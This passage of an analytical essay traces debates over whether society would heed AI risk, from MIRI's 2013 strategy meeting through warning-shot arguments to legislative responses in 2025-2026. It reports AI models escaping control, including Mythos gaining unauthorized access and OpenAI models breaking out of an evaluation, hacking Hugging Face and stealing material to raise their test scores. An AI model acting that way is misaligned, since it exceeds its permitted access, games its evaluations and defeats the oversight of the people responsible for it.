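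The optimists rarely answer that current measures are enough. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett says explicitly that he is not claiming this. Legislators wrote the present rules while AI still had a tiny effect on the world, and he expects the rules to become much stricter as that effect grows. The two sides can therefore agree about existing laws and still disagree about whether stricter ones will come in time and whether they would work.

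### An illustrative calculation

This section puts a probability on each step of a path to safety to show where the disagreement lies. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same method for a path to catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split the path into six claims and judged the later ones on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

Suppose that in 2013 an optimist and a pessimist had each estimated the probability of every step. The numbers here are invented for illustration, although the pessimist's 85% for visible signals is consistent with Muehlhauser's remark that the chance of AI arriving without them was above 10%. The last column shows how the pessimist's total changes if only that step uses the optimist's figure.

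| Step | Optimist | Pessimist | Pessimist's total with the optimist's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see AI coming | 95% | 85% | 6% |
| Elites take safety measures, if people see it coming | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| Things go well, if elites take measures | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| All three | 68% | 5% | |

Persuading the pessimist about visible signals barely changes the total, and persuading them that elites will act adds about three percentage points. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the last step. That step had the least support in 2013, and events since then have done the least to settle it.

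Now suppose both of them look at what had happened by December 2026 and, generously, raise the first two figures to 100%. The optimist's total goes up from 68% to 80% and the pessimist's from 5% to 10%. Both are more hopeful than before, yet the gap between them has widened from 63 points to 70. This helps explain how a decade of official reports, institutes and laws could leave the two camps as far apart as ever. (These totals cover only one route to a good outcome. AI might also turn out to be safe when nobody has taken any measures, and a person who thinks alignment is easy would add a good deal for that.)

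The estimate depends on what counts as a safety measure. If a published safety plan counts, elites have certainly taken measures, but hardly anyone would give those plans an 80% chance of keeping a superhuman machine under control. If only an enforceable limit on dangerous training counts, an 80% chance of success is easier to defend, but the 90% chance that elites take measures is much too high, because no legislature had passed such a limit by December 2026. An optimist who counts California's disclosure law as a measure, but gives it the chance of success that a strict limit might deserve, is using two different definitions.

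## Whether there would be a moment when everyone saw the danger

In 2013 safety advocates also disagreed about whether and how society would change its mind about AI risk. Five people argued about this on 27 October at a meeting on MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. Their critics were Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell, and two young Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who would later run Anthropic. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the wording is approximate, but all five approved a summary of their disagreements.

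### Three expectations in one room

Yudkowsky observed that civilization was not handling the problem on its own and did not particularly expect this to change, so he thought MIRI had to do the work itself. He complained that people who proposed ways of making AI safe hardly ever asked how their ideas could fail, although anyone in computer security does so routinely. Karnofsky's explanation was that people criticize their own ideas once they take a subject seriously, and hardly anyone took this one seriously yet. He said that in other young fields, people who engaged casually had said stupid things, and the thinking improved once the field gained some credibility.

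In the full transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky described the theory that most people will take AI risk seriously after a "watershed moment where people agree that AI is imminent". Amodei said he had offered that theory himself. Yudkowsky was willing to discuss a great event thirty years away, but his own theory was simpler. He saw the risk being neglected and said, "I assume it will continue to be that way."

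Karnofsky thought the watershed theory might be true, but that attention could also grow in other ways. He thought MIRI could do a lot of good by raising the issue's standing among the right academics, without any dramatic event. He wanted AI safety to become a field like string theory, full of brilliant people who did not depend on Yudkowsky, because he thought the problem was far too hard for a small team. Yudkowsky objected that he could not picture everyone learning how to build a safe AI without somebody having learned how to build an unsafe one five years earlier.

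Karnofsky's view best describes what researchers did over the next nine years. Amodei and Steinhardt did part of this work themselves when they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and support for safety research rose among surveyed researchers before ChatGPT's release. The watershed theory better describes governments, which did little before ChatGPT and a great deal in the year after it. Yudkowsky's assumption doesn't fit what either researchers or governments did.

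Amodei pointed to the weakness of that assumption during the meeting. Yudkowsky had said that he trusted his observation of the neglect more than any theory about its cause. Amodei replied that people should doubt their reading of an observation if it makes no sense given everything else they know. Yudkowsky answered that people's views harden as they pile up justifications for them, and that he wanted to stay ready for surprises, such as learning the next day that the National Security Agency had been running a project on safe AI for ten years. Relying on observation is a sensible way to describe the present, but expecting neglect to continue requires a view about its cause. If people neglected AI risk because AI seemed remote, they would stop neglecting it once AI seemed close.

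### Claims that could be tested

Yudkowsky said he had been trying to put his pessimism about civilization into "more easily-testable terms", and he predicted whether the AI field would accept two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. He thought advocates probably could not persuade the field of this, but he would not be too surprised if they did. The second idea, that human values are fragile, implies that a future that got everything right except consciousness would lose all its value, not just one per cent of it. He was sure that advocates could not persuade most top researchers of this.

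Amodei expected the whole field to accept the logic of the paperclip machine. Yudkowsky replied by describing a visit to MIT where a researcher had asked why anyone would want a machine's goals to stay fixed, as if machines were children who should go their own way.

The evidence on both predictions is indirect. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have come to fear that AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejected the fear of extinction. The median researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. That seems low for someone who believes that human values are fragile, but such a person might still expect engineers to get the values right.

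Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand engineered viruses but not nanotechnology, and that AI was "just beyond them". As part of his evidence, he cited the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that he believed had tried and failed to win over academics.

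In the agreed summary, Karnofsky and Amodei hold that it is relatively easy to rally people behind safety and get useful action, while Yudkowsky holds that it is hard. Amodei gave as examples that NASA took asteroids seriously, that the Pentagon's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology for safety reasons, and that President Obama had given the geneticist George Church $100 million. Karnofsky thought powerful people would back a call for caution once someone told them a technology had implications for national security. Yudkowsky could imagine politicians paying $100 million for AI to fight terrorists, but doubted anyone could explain the safety problem to them.

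In 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration about control and alignment, which contradicted the claim that AI was beyond governments. In 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the US government roughly followed Karnofsky's national security route. But officials worried mainly about hackers, a danger they already knew, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's doubt about explaining the harder problem.

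His firmest forecast that day was a passing remark about machine ethics. He said that nobody was under pressure to work on it, and that this would probably not change "until the end of the world". He had once predicted that a bank's lending software would learn to reject people with typically black names, and he said that something like this had since happened. His forecast about pressure was unconditional, and it was wrong, since European law now regulates AI in lending and hiring.

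### The smoke under the door

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky extended his doubts about a watershed into a general argument that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no public signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act on a danger at once. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, and Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire. People obey alarms anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the bell, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

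His main evidence was a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

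If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Nearly all eight groups should therefore have reported it, but only three did. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees two people who look calm. Yudkowsky thought the effect was large enough to hold up despite psychology's replication problems, though he allowed for some doubt.

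He believed the same thing was happening with AI. He thought many people who said they were too uncertain about AGI to act were really afraid of looking silly. As a test, he asked people to imagine that they and everyone else on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everyone agreed on the right response. If acting now felt much easier in that case, uncertainty about dates was not what was stopping them.

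### Why he expected no signal

Yudkowsky used articles by leading AI scientists to list what would convince them that AGI was near. They would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, and when their systems impressed them in ways that still seemed like magic. He argued that these conditions would hold only when AGI had practically arrived.

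Companies pay top engineers to do what is barely possible, so the work always feels hard to them. Yet a single computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the entire field had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier. Engineers therefore can't tell much from their daily frustration about what will be possible in five years.

Experts have also misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. Yudkowsky thought there was a significant probability that people outside a secret project would see little sign of AGI until somebody used it.

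Milestones don't settle the matter either, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could play chess using narrow methods. Yudkowsky took DeepMind's AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but he knew that others could explain it away.

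At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60% on these puzzles, and the researcher said they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a program had scored up to 70%. The second researcher seems to have been right, but only narrowly, since programs reached 90% in 2019.

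Surveys gave him another reason to distrust long forecasts. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, some were asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every job, and their answer was 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and they said 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had just answered questions about particular jobs, and may have given a later date for all jobs to be consistent with those answers. That may explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that the order of questions can easily move an expert's forecast by decades.

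"So there isn't going to be a fire alarm," he concluded. "Period."

### Two claims, and a gap between them

The essay predicts that no event before AGI itself will create common knowledge that AGI is near, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. It advises starting work on alignment without waiting for such an event.

Yudkowsky had independent reasons for the advice. He borrowed Stuart Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing that day. He had also noticed in MIRI's early years that people who planned to give money "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" a year later. He told people who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months coming up with the best plan they could, and to publish it even if it was bad.

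He expected governments to delay in the same way. He wrote that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those passwords. He called this the law of continued failure, and it gives a reason for his 2013 assumption that neglect would continue.

Starting work early could be good advice even if there is a moment when everyone sees the danger, because that moment might come three years before AGI, too late for a research project that needs ten. The advice could also be poor even if no such moment comes, since work begun so early may turn out to be useless.

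Yudkowsky's forecast has a gap in its reasoning. He explained that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire and works by giving people permission to act. He then argued at length that the evidence for AGI would always be open to dispute. Even if he is right, people could still get permission to act without conclusive evidence, as they do from a fire alarm.

Public expressions of concern can spread without new evidence. Suppose ten legislators privately worry about AI. The first will say so once one respected person has, the second once two people have, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for ten. All of them stay silent until a famous scientist speaks. The first legislator then follows, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten are speaking in public, although none of them has changed their estimate of the risk.

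Katja Grace (2021) wrote that she forcefully agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with its understanding of fire alarms, the essay's central comparison. She argued that people don't usually deal with risks by waiting for one signal. Instead, evidence builds up, discussion grows, and some brave people speak up early. She did not claim that an alarm for AGI was coming. If she is right, the lack of one is less worrying than Yudkowsky thought, because society often responds to risks without an alarm.

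One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. A group could likewise decide beforehand which advance in AI to treat as an alarm, and practise its response. The laboratories' safety frameworks are arrangements of this kind. OpenAI's framework led it to pause some training in August 2026 without anyone having to agree that AGI was near. Another forum user had observed that an event can be a fire alarm for one group and mean little to everyone else, and this fits the events of that August fairly well.

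### After ChatGPT

Events since ChatGPT's release test several things Yudkowsky expected in 2017. The last two rows of the table come from a scenario he made up as an illustration, so they should count for less.

| What Yudkowsky described in 2017 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sign before AGI that everyone accepts as proof that it is near | Probably still true |
| Any general panic unconnected with real progress, perhaps set off by a film | Wrong, since ChatGPT was real progress |
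| A panic about fairly trivial dangers | Mostly wrong, with extinction prominent in 2023 and attacks on critical networks in 2026 |
| Heads of research groups still ridiculing the fear | Mixed, since three leading heads signed the 2023 extinction statement and LeCun, at Meta, dismissed the fear |
| Sceptics noting that no AI writes computer science papers or converses sensibly | Out of date, since AI does both |

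In January 2024 MIRI acknowledged that it had underestimated how receptive the public and policymakers would be to arguments about existential risk, and it called their responses "pretty reasonable". In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At one of the Senate forums, Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their probability of doom while staff took notes. MIRI said it would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023.

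Because MIRI was turning to politics, it had some reason to report that politicians were listening, but it also changed what it did. It had focused mostly on alignment research and technical audiences, but now put policy and communications first. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If that proved impossible for the time being, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. Some researchers lost their jobs in the change. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a post by one of them, reports that the institute eliminated its Agent Foundations team, which had studied the theory of how reasoning agents work.

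MIRI made the change partly because of the better reception and partly because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's strength was still research, and she expected influencing laboratories to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her caution about regulation looks sound for the US federal government, which repealed its one binding rule a year later, but less sound for Europe and California.

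In a forum discussion after ChatGPT's release, a commenter who worked at OpenAI went further than MIRI, saying that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance. The commenter claimed to have told Yudkowsky so beforehand, and proposed as a rule of thumb that people take AI risk as seriously as they take AGI. Hinton and Bengio fit the rule, but Russell, who worried early, is an exception. The rule is a gradual version of the watershed theory, and it implies that governments could hardly have acted much sooner, because few officials took AGI seriously before 2023.

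A second commenter had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme because they trusted people who trusted Yudkowsky. They replied that the basic idea of the fire alarm essay had turned out to be false, since developments had alarmed a good number of people and significantly changed the situation. The commenter had learned to treat Yudkowsky's statements about how the world works as hypotheses unless a clear model supports them. But they thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been warranted, and still expected some government interventions to do serious harm.

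Both commenters had good grounds for their criticism. After May 2023 a senator or a chief executive could talk about extinction without seeming ridiculous, which Yudkowsky had said would never happen.

The watershed theory was not entirely right either, because it holds that "everyone" will take the danger seriously after the watershed. Less than two years after the extinction statement, Vice President Vance was mocking such worries in front of other governments. Voicing them had become more acceptable in some circles than in others, and in Washington it became somewhat less acceptable again until Mythos reversed the change. Neither theory described concern that spread to only some people, faded among some of them, and then returned.

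The advice to act without waiting is harder to judge. Safety researchers who began before 2022 had papers, colleagues and technical terms ready when officials started asking questions, and the Bletchley Declaration used some of those terms. But starting early did not guarantee results. MIRI itself began a new programme of alignment research in 2017, the year of the essay, and judged by the end of 2020 that it had largely failed. Waiting for ChatGPT would probably have been a mistake, since nobody knew it was coming, but the best argument for starting early is that research takes a long time, whether or not there is an alarm.

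### The defence, and whether it still holds

A defender of the essay can reply that attention rose after ChatGPT but agreement that AGI was imminent did not. On this reading, Yudkowsky predicted that people would never agree on when AGI would arrive, and so far they have not.

In 2023 there was a strong case that the danger was not imminent. A survey of AI researchers late that year produced a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey had forecast, but still more than two decades away. Even MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In a poll that autumn, their median forecast was 9 years and their mean was 14.6, and one of them expected it to take 52.

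By late 2026 there is more evidence against this view, because the criteria Yudkowsky collected in 2017 no longer seem out of reach. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which meets the first criterion for at least one laboratory. Amodei says that models do most of the coding at the leading AI companies, so the work has presumably become easier in some respects. Another criterion was machines that impress people in conversation, and after ChatGPT's release a reader returned to the essay to ask whether this meant ChatGPT was already an AGI. The White House now uses the term "super intelligence", and a Chinese party journal refers to an intelligence explosion.

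None of this amounts to common knowledge about when AGI will arrive. Trump's "super intelligence" is a new name for all AI, so using it does not commit anyone to a forecast. The timetables of the new laws are more informative. The annual audits in Illinois start in 2028, and most measures in the strictest bill before Congress would begin 18 months after it passed. Legislators convinced that AGI would arrive next year would presumably set earlier dates. This is imperfect evidence, because legislatures are slow even in emergencies, and lawmakers may accept a late date to win votes.

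Taken literally, the defence probably still holds, but it matters much less now. In 2017 the lack of agreement was important because Yudkowsky thought it would leave people too embarrassed to act. Since then, governments have passed laws and OpenAI has stopped training runs while people were still arguing about when AGI would come. The defence could also become impossible to refute, since somebody will always disagree. Even real fire alarms don't persuade everyone, and one reader of the essay said he normally ignores them.

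A survey could test the defence by asking officials and researchers whether they expect AGI within, say, five years, and what share of their colleagues they think would say yes. If most said yes but thought few colleagues would, they would be in the same position as the students in the smoke, and Yudkowsky's diagnosis would still apply. If most said yes and thought most colleagues would too, the common knowledge he thought impossible would exist, at least within that group. If most said no, the laws and pauses of 2025 and 2026 would show that institutions can act on the danger without believing that AGI is close.

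## Whether a serious incident would move governments

A government that doubts AGI is near might still act if an AI did something frightening. Safety advocates call such an event a warning shot if it stops short of catastrophe, and some have counted largely on one to persuade governments. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued that they would be disappointed. He published it eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

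### The pandemic as a practice run

Soares based his argument on COVID. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological dangers. He saw this as practice for AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was a far larger shock than any likely AI incident.

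The ban he wanted was also a modest demand. It would cover gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. Governments often fund this work, and he described the force behind it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Yet by his account, advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" against it, even after a disaster. AI has some of the world's richest companies behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract, so he saw no reason to expect advocates to win restrictions on AI after a disaster.

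This argument only works if the advocates really tried, which is doubtful. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, another forum post, says that leading biosecurity experts were not very focused on a ban because they thought there were easier ways to make progress. One reader wanted to see the campaigns and policy papers behind what Soares had called a valiant effort. Another described a real defeat, the loss of $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better plan, and blamed it on too little work to win public support.

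Officials may also not have seen COVID as a warning about laboratories, since they usually said the virus came from animals. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine research, and vaccines protect against viruses of any origin. He added that it takes little imagination to get from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one, far less than to get from a misbehaving AI of today to a hostile superintelligence.

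Governments look more responsive over the longer history of virus research than over the two years Soares considered. Vaniver, a commenter on his post, pointed out that the United States had stopped funding gain-of-function work in 2014, after an uproar in 2011, and had let the moratorium expire. A 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules, and ended such funding altogether in countries such as China. By then the White House officially favoured the view that the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory. The 2014 restriction therefore came without a pandemic, while the 2025 restriction came five years after one began, when different people were in office. Soares was too pessimistic about the outcome, at least in the United States, but five years is a long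 time to wait if AI is improving quickly.

### How much governments would have to do

One of two reasons for hope that Soares considered was that AI might need only small or imprecise government action. He said he didn't really understand this view, but guessed that regulators might only need to avoid breaking up a company that is about to solve alignment, or might only need to stop a dictatorship from building AI first.

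His readers offered better versions. One pointed out that a few countries control the chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips, so for some years their governments could shape what everyone else does with AI. Another argued that governments more easily take actions they already have a template for, such as sanctions. The American directive of June 2026 against two Anthropic models supports both points. A single government took two frontier models off the market within days, using something close to an export control, without a treaty or a new act of Congress.

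The other reason for hope was that sympathetic advisers would have more standing in twenty years, since effective altruists had been working on pandemic policy for only a few. Soares had some sympathy for this argument, but he doubted that sensible advisers have much influence. He asked why they would have so much more of it in 2041 than in 2021, and compared the hope to a party member's confidence that the party will become popular, take power and carry out its programme.

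Sympathetic people reached government much sooner than 2041. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, about eighteen months after Soares's post. But a little over a year later, the next administration renamed the institute and changed its mission, so seniority did not guarantee lasting influence.

### One failure, or the whole record

In the most popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, argued that governments are so large and varied that they can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He considered COVID one example and "not overwhelmingly strong evidence". He still gave only about a 10% chance that governments would behave sanely about AGI. Other readers listed cases of strong or sensible government action, including work on the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the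 American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A commenter who had been in Britain during the pandemic came away feeling that influencing policy was easy and neglected.

Asteroids and Y2K are weak precedents for restraining a profitable industry, because nobody wanted the asteroid or the bug. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons turned out to have little use in modern warfare, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

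Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, since many states had reason to want them and few have built them. But both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller countries. Yudkowsky has pointed out another difference from AI, that bombs do not produce "streams of gold" up to some unknown point and then set fire to the atmosphere. A government restraining AI would have to give up that wealth without knowing where the point was.

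Bensinger thought most of these examples missed the point because he considered AGI a harder problem than anything governments had ever handled, including Y2K and nuclear weapons. Before placing much hope in governments, he wanted clear signs that advocates could get at least one to perform better than any government in history. He saw the pandemic as a rare chance to show this, but thought governments had not even matched their own past successes. He advised preferring plans that could survive without policy, though not giving up on policy.

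His standard follows from his view of how hard alignment is, and people who think alignment is only moderately hard have no reason to accept that standard. It also measures whether the response to the risk is adequate rather than how much attention the risk receives.

Two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, replied that they had never expected a warning shot to work mainly through governments. They hoped it would change the behaviour of laboratories that were already sensitive to the risk. Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, thought a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did happen, he thought there was an 80% chance that society would put more resources into alignment and be more careful about building more capable systems. He also expected that OpenAI would then shift most of its resources to alignment research.

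Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated how often warning shots would decide the outcome in a world otherwise heading for disaster. He gave a 75% chance that at least one would occur, 50% that safety advocates would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, and 5% that the plan would make the difference. Multiplying these gives about 0.66%, which Lifland thought was high for a single route to safety. As with the disagreement over elites in 2013, the last step matters most, since giving the plan a 50% chance of making the difference would have made the total ten times as large.

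### Betting on a warning shot

One of Soares's readers had set up a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In October 2022 the price implied a 7% chance that by 2028 a prominent event would cause mainstream AI researchers to start taking the risk more seriously. The forecast was about researchers, so it is weak evidence of how legislators would react.

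A related market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, had a stricter test. A single event had to make at least two of six named organizations, including OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, sharply change direction and put substantially more effort into alignment. Gradual changes of attitude did not count. In December 2025 the price was 18%. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 might count as a sharp change by one of the six, but Anthropic was not on the list, and no other listed organization is known to have made a comparable announcement. On that evidence, those who bet against a warning shot had the better case, even though the kind of incident the market was about had happened.

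### Forgotten like an oil spill

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, wrote a story in 2022 about how the next few decades might go. In it, a criminal uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. One AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. A medical AI hacks a large cluster of computers and tries to recruit members of the public for an unexplained experiment. People worry after each incident but forget it as quickly as they would an oil spill, because a politician's post or a celebrity's new partner draws their attention away.

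Stefan Schubert found this implausible. Everybody understands oil spills, so one spill gives people little reason to expect many more. The harm in Hobbhahn's story came from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming much more powerful every year, so Schubert expected people to be more alarmed by it.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objected to waiting for a serious incident. She thought hoping for a disaster was callous and also a mistake, because people do not automatically know what to conclude from one. For example, she imagined an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients after deciding that this would minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people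 are asking whether those patients should have been on life support.

According to Elmore, an incident works as a warning only if people already know that such an incident would confirm the danger, they recognize it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step, so most of the work has to happen before the incident. She counted ChatGPT as a successful warning in her own case because she knew enough about language to understand what a talking computer meant, and she left her job to campaign. She thought advocates had wasted other chances by arguing over definitions, for example when machines began to pass versions of the Turing test.

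A study that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock worked on suggests that a serious incident might change some people's minds very little. It brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and said they would raise it only to 0.25% after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. This is better evidence about belief than about policy, because a legislator could vote for a law after 100,000 deaths without expecting extinction.

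Some of Elmore's readers preferred to talk about windows of opportunity, periods when politicians are unusually willing to listen, whatever the reason. One suggested having finished policy proposals ready for such a period. Elmore agreed, and replied that nobody can take advantage of one without having done the groundwork.

Bensinger thought a warning shot was more likely to do harm than good. He defined it as an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly. He gave an 85% chance that one in 2023 would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make matters a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better, though he called these numbers unreliable. He reasoned that fear adds only one thing to a person's understanding of the problem, and a good response requires many others. Frightened officials might slow down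 the most careful laboratories and leave the reckless ones alone, or conclude that AI was powerful and pour money into it.

### What followed the incidents of 2025 and 2026

The largest burst of government activity so far came in 2023, after the release of impressive products rather than a disaster. This is evidence that politicians do not act only after deaths, but it does not show how they react to an incident. Later cases are more useful for that.

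Governments responded most quickly to a harm that has little to do with losing control of AI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. His father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In October California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Tech Policy Press reported that by December a House subcommittee had advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about chatbots. The California bill was older than the lawsuit, and other families had already lost children, so the case did not cause everything that followed. But it met Elmore's conditions, because people understood at once what had gone wrong and what they wanted companies to do.

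Even here Congress was slow. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of AI bills, showed only one enacted law in December 2025. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI.

The case of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 involved both a demonstration of hacking ability and a small escape. Anthropic disclosed that a version in use inside the company had gained unauthorized access, and that a researcher learned of it from an email the model sent him while he was eating lunch in a park. Safety advocates had warned about this sort of behaviour for years. But Bullock links the change in Washington to the model's hacking ability, and the order and directive that followed in June addressed misuse by criminals or foreign states.

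The incident of July 2026 is the best test of Soares's argument. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reconstructed it for *TIME*. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack vulnerable software, and had left an internal service for downloading approved programs open to them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

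Hobbhahn, whose story depicted the world shrugging off such events, called this one "an important wake-up call". Soares told reporters that people had to take it as a warning shot "to not make them smarter", and that this would probably require global collaboration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In a 2022 post, he had predicted that governments would not heed a warning shot. Asking them to heed this one did not contradict that prediction.

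Several official and company actions followed, but some of them were already on the way.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Was it under way before 21 July? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, since two days is very little time to draft a bill |
| 23 July | Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act | Yes, its core came from a draft released in June |
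| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training | No, but a threshold in its own safety framework was also a cause |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Unclear, and a second OpenAI escape had happened nine days earlier |
| 4 December | Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI | Partly, since one was a revised FRONTIER Act |

The Kill Switch Act is the most direct response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In some emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act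 instead asked for independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors had the text ready when the news broke, the kind of preparation Elmore's readers had recommended.

A kill switch would probably not have helped much in July, because someone has to notice an escape before they can use one. Hugging Face said the agents had been at work over a weekend, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. The September escape gave the bill's supporters a better example, because the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

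The July incident also exposed a gap in existing state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report critical incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident was a real loss of control but fell below this threshold, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what its models had done. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version that legislators first passed would have required disclosure, and blamed lobbying for the change.

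People soon disagreed about what the incident meant, as Elmore had predicted. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money, because investors hear that the models are powerful. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) denied that the lesson was about an AI going rogue and argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The incident was less surprising within OpenAI. The employee who spoke to Booth said that from outside the company it felt like a big warning shot, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

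Schubert was right to expect alarm. Politicians and journalists were still discussing the escape months later, though it had killed nobody and done limited damage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, was pressing for his bill in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. Soares has so far been right about the laws, because Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, four and a half months after the disclosure. The clearest change came at OpenAI, where Hubinger and Shah had told people to look, but it was much smaller than the wholesale shift to alignment research that Larsen expected.

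## Why forecasts of neglect missed, and who caused the response

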